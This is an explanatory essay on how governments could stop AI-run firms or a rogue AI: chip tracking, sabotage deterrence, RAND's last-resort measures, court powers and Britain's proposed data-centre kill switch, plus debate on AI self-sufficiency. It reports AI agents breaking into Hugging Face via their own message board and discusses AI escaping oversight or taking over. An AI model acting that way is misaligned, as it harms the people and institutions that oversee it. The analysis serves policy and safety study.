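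Governments have made more progress on finding chips than on stopping them. The most practical electronic method measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspections were currently good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

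Chip tracking is already partly in use. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, and CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking rules, points to working prototypes on the H100. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

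Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the rule. He also objects that the "periodic" inspections the bill allows might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill.

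The act would do little about an automated economy in the United States, because it covers chips that leave the country and most AI chips are in American data centres. It would let officials locate diverted chips, but they would still need the landlord, the police or the electricity company to switch them off.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Controlling chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do the same work with fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take between 25 and 10,000 in two years.

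Falling computing needs could undo most of the effect of a supply ban. In the earlier example, firms with 6 million chips that last five years run short after ten months. If the computing power they needed fell by two-thirds each year, they wouldn't run short until about the last week of the fifth year. The estimates are for training, so they may not apply to the everyday work of running a factory. Progress might also slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Even so, a supply ban could stop working while every chip factory obeyed it.

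Barnett thinks governments that want to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as chips. Restricting research is easier while only a few people can advance the field, because a government can keep track of them. If AI systems did the research, watching people would achieve much less.

Developers are also learning to train one model across many small clusters of chips in different places. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but either would intrude more on people who were doing nothing wrong.

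### Copies that nobody can recall

Shutting down data centres becomes less effective as a model spreads to more owners and countries. A cloud company can close an account on its own servers, but it can't delete a copy that a customer has downloaded. Once thousands of people have a model small enough to run on a few chips, officials have to find small clusters instead of large data centres.

It is hard to prove that a model has been deleted, even when its developer cooperates. Training a large model leaves copies on many chips and in many saved versions, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A government that deleted every copy might therefore fail to convince its rivals, who would then have reason to keep copies of their own.

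He rates how easily people could reverse each kind of change. He thinks they could repair a failure in chip monitoring and, with difficulty, round up chips that had spread. But he considers it almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a more efficient way to train one. On his ratings, governments could permanently lose control over software and still be able to recover some control over hardware.

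Barnett also argues that these changes have no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can know before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early. His institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued for stopping development of superhuman AI, but his argument about uncertainty doesn't depend on that conclusion.

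### When someone else can make the chips

Governments lose control of supply when a manufacturer outside their reach, such as one in a country that refuses to join the ban, can make enough chips. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia led the main suppliers in the last quarter of 2025 with sales of 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total. Google came second with 976,000, and the Chinese company Huawei sold 132,000, or about 3 per cent.

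A ban without China would therefore still have stopped nearly all new supply at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents by then, up almost fivefold from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The world's stock grew about twice as much over the same period if it kept to Emberson's trend. Some of China's chips came from abroad. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

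The AI-run firms might also make the chips themselves, as Critch's production web would need to. Barnett thinks a simple new way of making advanced chips is unlikely to emerge soon, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have taken decades to mature. AI could shorten that time, but nobody knows by how much.

An automated firm could buy a chipmaker much more quickly than it could invent a new process. It would still depend on outside suppliers for machines, chemicals and spare parts, which people could withhold. This lever would last as long as at least one essential supplier was willing to refuse. Officials who watched only for new factories might not notice when AI systems started making the sales decisions at existing ones.

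### Threatening a rival's data centres

A government may also want to stop AI-run firms in another country, where it can't give orders. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects in order to deter them. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance, or about to lose control of its AI, could respond with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a physical strike on a data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and contends that the threat already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

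To keep the threat stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside the centres. Each measure reduces either the damage from using the lever or the chance that using it starts a war by mistake.

Sabotage would stop working as a deterrent once it could no longer do lasting damage. A state can't strike a data centre that it hasn't found, and destroying one achieves little if copies of the same model are running in a hundred others. The threat of sabotage may hasten this, because a government that fears an attack has good reason to hide, fortify or spread out its data centres. Doing so would also make it harder for that government to shut them down.

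A threat also fails if nobody believes it. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but expects that those frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be willing to enforce the same limits on others. That is plausible when the danger is a single project to build a superintelligence. But a country that bought its medicines and machine parts from a rival's automated factories would find it much harder to bomb the data centres that ran them, especially if the only evidence of danger was a slow change in whom the factories served.

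Deterrence also works only if the threatened party can back down. A government threatened with sabotage can protect its investment by stopping the project. But if competition among thousands of firms drives the project and the government can no longer control them, it can't comply. The saboteur could still destroy some of the firms' chips, but it would then be fighting the firms and might start a war with their government as well.

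### Last resorts against an AI spread around the world

Governments might discover the danger only after the software had spread to more computers than anyone could find. Vermeer (2025) considered that situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study that RAND published in November 2025. He assumed an AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat, and examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global effect. He excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

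The most destructive measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by nuclear explosions above the atmosphere, which can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong effects over a tenth of the world's land. Nobody could know the result in advance, because buildings shield the equipment inside, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. The pulse could wreck the power grid that people depend on and leave the AI in better shape than its opponents. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the measure may not be viable, and that less harmful options, such as cutting power to specific targets, would probably be better where officials can identify those targets.

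The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three approaches. Interfering with the system that routes traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is a more manageable target, because American organisations run nine of its 12 groups of central servers and organisations in allied countries run the other three. But people need website names more than machines do, and a capable AI could use those addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole network quickly would be impossible, because it has more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links.

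At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to remove it without the internet, while the loss of payments, traffic control and industrial systems caused enormous harm.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative. People might have to loosen their control over a hunter for it to win, and it might then become a second rogue AI. The hunter's advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. AI-run firms that legally owned their data centres would not need to steal it.

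Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that preventing the situation matters most. His study consists of reasoned judgements, most of which nobody can test safely. Its narrow scope may also make the outlook seem too bleak, because he assumes that governments have made no joint plans. If they had agreed beforehand who would close which data centres and networks, he argues, they could act quickly in many places at once and do less damage than any of the three measures would.

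## Courts, regulators and emergency shutdown orders

Officials usually need legal authority to cut a firm's power or switch off its chips, because a utility or cloud company that broke a customer's contract could face an expensive lawsuit. A court order or a statute protects companies that comply and punishes those that refuse. The law can also act on an AI-run firm directly, but only while somebody can enforce it.

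### How a court order takes effect

An injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, is the fastest tool courts have. A US federal judge can issue a temporary one within hours, even before hearing the other side, though it normally expires after 14 days. To get an order that lasts until trial, the plaintiff usually has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would probably cause harm that money can't repair. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough.

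If a firm ignores an injunction, the judge can fine it or jail its managers until they comply. If the firm has no human managers, the judge can't jail anyone, and a fine works only if a bank hands over the money. The firms in Critch's story have stopped using human-managed banks, so a judge there would have to send officers into the building to switch off the machines.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm it has caused, which encourages a profit-seeking firm to take care. But no firm can pay more than it owns, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, any further damages cost it nothing.

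Regulators can also withdraw a licence from a bank, a power station or a drug maker. American agencies normally have to give a warning and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the violation was deliberate or public safety is at stake. But a company doesn't need a licence to let software manage it, so many AI-run firms would have no licence to withdraw. Courts can order the seizure of a firm's property, which again requires people to go and take it. Officials who seized an automated factory might be unable to run it without the firm's software.

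In an emergency, a government can act without going to court first. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage, for instance to supplies of food, water or energy. The regulations can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government used these powers in the act's first 20 years.

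The United States has already taken legal action against software that nobody controls. In August 2022, the Treasury banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital currency came from. Its core programs ran on thousands of computers around the world, and even their developers could no longer change or delete them. Many customers left, and prosecutors charged the developers, but the programs kept running. In November 2024, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't treat these programs as property, because nobody owned them, and the Treasury lifted the ban four months later. These legal actions affected the people who built and used the software, but similar measures would have less effect on AI-run firms that traded mainly with one another.

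### Why the law could fail first

Cutting off a firm's power works whether or not the firm has done anything illegal, but a court can act only against a legal wrong. Critch's firms sell good products very cheaply, which is what competition law is meant to encourage. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly applied a "consumer welfare standard", under which they consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less choice. A rival that accuses a company of setting prices to drive it out of business has to prove that the company sells below cost and is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. An automated firm with very low costs could undercut every human-run competitor without ever selling below cost.

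In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), the legal scholar Lina Khan argued that antitrust law's consumer welfare standard overlooks the dangers of a dominant company that keeps its prices low. The standard does not always prevent action against such a company, though. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, which is free to users, partly because Google could overcharge advertisers. An AI-run firm might similarly harm its suppliers or workers. But if a thousand firms each compete fairly and together use up a region's water, antitrust law does not address the problem. Environmental law might, if somebody could show which firms were responsible.

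A firm can also register in a country with weaker rules within days and run its software there, although its factories take longer to move. Courts generally refuse to collect foreign governments' fines, so the stricter country can punish the firm only through property within its borders or by closing its market to the firm's goods, which also hurts the country's own customers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain, and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation for the delays and sees them as a reason for restraint. In Critch's stories, countries relax their rules for the same reason.

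Regulators may also depend on the firms they regulate, as government already does for ordinary computing. In a June 2026 Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins said that about 55 per cent of central government organisations keep more than 60 per cent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, had asked ministers for seven years how much the government relied on Amazon and Microsoft, and found that nobody kept track. A regulator that ordered such a company to shut down could lose its own email and case files.

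Officials need the firms' information too. When 15 American states wrote to OpenAI to demand the facts it held about the July break-in at Hugging Face, their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cited news reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. An AI-run firm could answer such a demand with millions of accurate documents, too many for human lawyers to read.

Even with good evidence, a full court case can take longer than another lever remains usable. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020, won its ruling almost 46 months later and got an order on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after it sued. In the earlier invented example, cutting firms off from the grid stopped working after 18 or 36 months. If a case against those firms took as long as the Google case, they would stop needing the grid before the judge ruled on whether they had broken the law.

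### California's case against OpenAI

The response to the break-in shows how long it takes to begin legal action. OpenAI's agents took three days to get from their new message board into Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public what they had done on 21 July 2026. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced the 15 states' demand thirteen days later. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 24 August. California filed its lawsuit on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement.

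California was unusually well placed to act. OpenAI has its headquarters there, and KQED notes that its restructuring as a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. OpenAI had also already published a detailed account of the break-in, which was close to an admission.

Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that the state's suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards. The state argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

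A California court can order a defendant to end a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, and to pay for putting it right. If the state proved a nuisance, a judge could in principle forbid OpenAI to test such models without particular safeguards. California's consumer laws let a court prohibit misleading claims and impose penalties, generally up to $2,500 per violation. The total would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a great many violations.

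The case is in San Francisco Superior Court and has barely begun. A defendant in California has 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so OpenAI's answer could not have been due before 16 December. The company says it has improved safety since the summer. The rest of the case might take years. In California's best-known modern nuisance case, Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, won at trial nearly 14 years later and settled in 2019. That case concerned conduct from decades earlier, so it was probably slower than most.

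OpenAI changed course without waiting for a court. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company said in August it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its managers had good reason to care about its reputation. Bad publicity can work faster than a lawsuit, but only on a company whose decision-makers care what people think.

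Bonta insisted that OpenAI was responsible. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said. Assigning responsibility is straightforward while the people who built and ran a system work for an identifiable company in San Francisco. In a network of firms whose software had redesigned itself several times since anyone last understood it, a court might have to choose between blaming shareholders who had made none of the decisions and engineers who had left years before.

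### The British "kill switch"

Britain came closer than most countries to debating a power designed for this problem. On 2 June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel told colleagues that the government had "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre. His speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), promoted an amendment he had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Civil Contingencies Act might have let ministers order a shutdown, but it did not prepare data centres to carry one out. Much of Sobel's amendment, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), deals with that preparation.

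The amendment would have allowed the government to write regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would not have had this power until the government wrote those regulations.

The minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, acting by itself or under somebody's direction, had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network. The minister would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

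This definition is narrower than its supporters made it sound. It requires that something has already compromised a network, whereas Sobel said the switch would cover cases with sufficient evidence that things *will* go wrong. He also said it would cover the development of superintelligent AI, but the text counts an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. On a literal reading, that leaves out a model that a company is still training or testing in private. The definition would also exclude AI-run firms that compromised no network and obeyed every contract, however bad the results were for people.

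If ministers used these provisions, the regulations would have to make data centres that train or run AI:

- have the equipment they need to carry out a shutdown;
- keep a secure channel open for the minister's orders;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report the incident and take steps to prevent another before they reopen.

Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. Regulations under the amendment could also let the minister, or someone the minister chose, close premises and turn systems off if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing this crime or might be about to. Officials could then physically shut down a system that its operator refused to turn off.

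The minister would have to report a shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. After officials had closed a site or turned off its systems, the minister would have to give the operator written reasons and explain the operator's right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. The text requires notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a duty to give operators as much warning as possible. The text sets out a route to the High Court only for this kind of enforcement, but an operator could presumably challenge the original shutdown order through judicial review, the usual way to contest a minister's decision in court.

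The rest of the amendment covers guidance for planning and licensing authorities and six-monthly reports on the causes of AI emergencies. These reports would have to consider AI that can escape human oversight and "upend international stability". ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with Sobel on the proposal, points out in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that this description could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. The definition would not have affected when a minister could order a shutdown.

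Eleven MPs from several parties backed Sobel's kill switch amendment, and the Commons considered it on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments on which MPs voted that day, and Sobel's was not among them. The government won each vote by at least 84 votes, and the bill went to the House of Lords without the kill switch.

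Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea there. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that he called it a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The government rejected it on 11 September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Parliament had not voted on the switch, although some headlines said it had rejected it. The Lords were examining the bill in Grand Committee, where members can't force a vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. Peers could have brought the proposal back later and won, but the government's majority in the Commons could then have removed it, so the kill switch had no realistic route into law without ministers'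 support.

The government had meanwhile proposed a different power, set out in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister could order an organisation that provides essential services to disable or stop using a product or service if its use could create a risk to national security, whether or not the supplier was British. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and both Houses would normally have to approve the list of organisations that could receive one. A minister could, for example, order a water company to disconnect an AI service running in Texas, which would take away one of the AI's customers but leave it running.

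On 19 October, the government added another amendment, on AI and cyber security. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith reads it more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the government left much of the detail for later.

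### Three American proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

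| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Main difference | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Other notable powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

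The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give officials early information. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have learned about the agents' message board in May, although OpenAI's own staff saw it then and did not understand what it meant. The act would also let a victim like Hugging Face hold a developer liable without relying on an old legal doctrine such as public nuisance.

Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson reported, it would be about six times larger after those 18 months. Regulators need time to hire experts and write rules that survive a court challenge, but the response time should include those 18 months as well as the time Congress takes to agree.

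All three proposals focus on the developers of powerful models, but an AI-run firm is more likely to be a customer of those developers. A regulator could test a model thoroughly, approve it and still have no say over what happens when ten thousand companies use copies of it to trade with one another.

### Acting before anyone proves harm

The amount of proof officials need largely determines whether a legal power arrives in time.

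| Legal power | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act | Nothing: the developer has to wait for permission |
| British order to stop using a risky product | A minister's judgement that a risk to national security could arise |
| Injunction before trial | Evidence that serious harm is likely |
| Sobel's shutdown order | A compromised network and a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe |
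| Antitrust case against a dominant firm | Proof that its conduct harms competition |
| Damages | Harm that has already happened |

Slow proceedings delay whichever side needs permission to act, whether that is a company seeking to start or a government seeking to stop it. The best-known example of a company being delayed involves the drug thalidomide. In 1960, its American distributor asked the US Food and Drug Administration for approval. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By the time doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects in thousands of babies, the company still had no permission to sell it in the United States.

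Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, could refuse one product from one company. Automation, by contrast, arrives as thousands of small business decisions, and requiring government approval for each would halt ordinary commerce. A government could instead require approval for a few steps that are hard to reverse, such as an automated firm buying a gas pipeline or a chipmaker. Governments already review mergers before they happen, but the test under American merger law is whether a deal may reduce competition, and a software company's purchase of a pipeline usually wouldn't reduce it.

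### Objections to shutdown powers

Any power to shut down data centres could tempt a government to misuse it. A minister could declare an emergency and switch off the computers that host a hostile newspaper or an opposition party's website. Under Sobel's amendment, the minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within a week, and judges could ask whether the grounds were reasonable. Those checks would probably deter a government that expected to face voters and courts afterwards, but they would be less useful if the shutdown came three days before an election. Parliament could have added a rule that an order lapses after a day or two unless a judge confirms it, without delaying the shutdown in a real emergency.

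Someone else might also gain control of the switch. In the June debate, one MP said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China could be disabled remotely. Equipment that lets a minister shut down every large data centre in Britain within minutes would be an obvious target for a hostile state, or for an AI system trying to take its competitors offline. Sobel's amendment included a secure channel and exercises partly to address this risk. A safer design would send the minister's order to people at each site, who would check it and turn off the machines by hand. This would take somewhat longer, but an attacker would have nothing to trigger remotely.

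False alarms are harder to avoid, because a government that waits until it is certain will usually be too late. A shutdown is worth ordering if

probability that the alarm is real × harm the shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose, with invented figures, that a week's shutdown costs £2 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing £200 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 per cent. A minister who followed this rule and received only alarms just above that threshold would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and few governments would survive three such mistakes. If the economy came to rely on AI so heavily that a week's shutdown cost £40 billion, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, and the minister would have to wait for much better evidence. Shutting down one AI system instead of a whole data centre lowers the cost of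 a false alarm, and Sobel's amendment would have allowed either.

A shutdown could also cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Sobel's definition of a catastrophe includes large-scale disruption of essential services, which might result from switching off a data centre that runs hospital records or supermarket deliveries. His amendment would not have required the minister to weigh the harm a shutdown might cause against the harm it might prevent, whereas the government's power over risky products must be used proportionately. Regular shutdown drills, like those suggested earlier for power cuts, would give hospitals a reason to keep a way of working without the data centre.

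The government objected that much of the AI that matters to Britain runs elsewhere. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available abroad or other countries went on to develop them, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Kokotajlo, whose essay on AI takeover dates appeared earlier, partly agreed. Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) gives his view that one country can't make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. The United States is in a stronger position. Onwurah told the Commons that it had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. It could do that because Anthropic is an American company.

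The objection is convincing when the danger is a superintelligence under development in California, which Britain could stop only through an agreement with other countries. It is weaker for AI-run firms that do business in Britain. Their warehouses, factories and delivery robots are in Britain, and police can shut them down whatever happens to the software. If the firms managed those sites from servers abroad, officials could also order network companies to cut the connection. The sites would then stop or run on whatever local software they had.

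## Whether AI firms need people and people need AI firms

If officials shut down the warehouses and delivery robots of an AI-run firm that supplies most of a city's food, residents may suffer before the firm does. Using a lever therefore harms people more when they need the firms more. Whether the lever works also depends partly on how much the firms need people.

Each kind of dependence has its own threshold. AI-run firms cross the self-sufficiency threshold when they no longer need people. Workers, parts makers and fuel suppliers then can't stop them by refusing to help. People cross the reliance threshold when they depend on the firms so heavily that officials can still shut the firms down but can't accept the harm it would cause.

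The self-sufficiency threshold applies to the firms as a group. A robot maker that buys its steel and electricity from other automated companies can't survive alone, but the whole network might. Crossing the threshold removes only the levers that work by withholding something, so people can still close a valve or occupy a building if nobody stops them.

### Why reliance can come first

The firms are self-sufficient only when machines can do every essential task in their supply chain. People rely on the firms as soon as the firms provide one essential service that nobody else could take over in time. A city that stores five days of food and needs five weeks to arrange another supply has crossed the reliance threshold, even if the firm that feeds it employs thousands of people.

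Electricity grids are already in this position, even though they would soon fail without their engineers.

People also run out of supplies sooner than AI firms do. A city's food lasts for days, whereas AI chips can work for years without being replaced. If people and AI firms each withheld what the other needed, people would probably have to give in first.

The order could be reversed if AI systems became self-sufficient very quickly, before businesses had handed much of their work over to them.

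### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, which people define in different ways. She means a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

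Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to direct robots that repaired and eventually replaced power equipment and buildings. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also have to protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

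AI systems that could in principle build and maintain power plants might not have enough robots to take over in time from the people still doing this work. Cotra expects any delay in taking over to be short because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would hold them back by more than a couple of years.

She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten (by early 2036). She also warned against treating this as the moment when danger begins, because AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did some of the physical work.

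### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects self-sufficient AI to arrive decades later than Cotra does. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their conversation in the magazine Asterisk, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

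Lee's scepticism comes partly from an earlier mistake. Six years before the conversation, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he can't name any technical breakthrough they lacked. Humanoid robots are much harder to make. Lee argues that their hands are far less sensitive than human hands and that the robots cost too much to power and repair. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of affordable, durable copies.

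Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot designs useful. She also mentions a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. On that route, AI could become self-sufficient before people relied on it for much.

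Lee next objects that some knowledge has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know how to set particular machines and avoid particular faults. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because the chip shortage makes it profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing if automation is gradual, since the AI systems would learn while the experts were still there, but less convincing for work that few people do and nobody has much reason to automate.

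Supply chains involve a lot of such work. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire a person for the rest, because a simple robot bolted to the floor plus a worker who brings it parts is cheaper than a humanoid. Those workers would be scattered around the world, since a factory that needs material from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn many physical tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

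### How many robots and how many people

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Replacing that many people would take far more robots than anyone makes now. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. The existing supply of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

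Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoid robots factories could make if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if gearbox makers expand aggressively. These figures assume that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. Such help would speed up production.

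How many robots this would keep at work depends on how long each one lasts:

robots in use = robots made each year × working life in years

If factories make 10 million robots a year, the workforce would eventually reach 30 million if each robot lasts three years, but only 10 million if each lasts one year. Lee's concern about repairs therefore matters as much as the number of factories. But robots might work longer hours than people, so the firms might not need one robot for each human worker.

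Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work of producing chips and power. Lee would conclude he was wrong if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew rapidly, even if their hands worked poorly. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people still had an essential role. The rapid growth in the number of humanoids in 2025 is weak evidence against his view, because most buyers were not using the robots for work.

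Cotra also wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs. That number matters because workers could lose their power to stop the firms long before the firms can run without people. If the firms needed 10 million people, about one person in 800 worldwide would have to cooperate. If they needed only 1,000, one in eight million would be enough, and no strike or boycott is likely to leave so few people willing to work. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AI systems going. Governments might still stop such a group by guarding the few sites where it worked.

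Lee accepts that AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

### From bare survival to production supremacy

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation that she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. They apply to any industry, including what she calls AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI systems, such as chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants.

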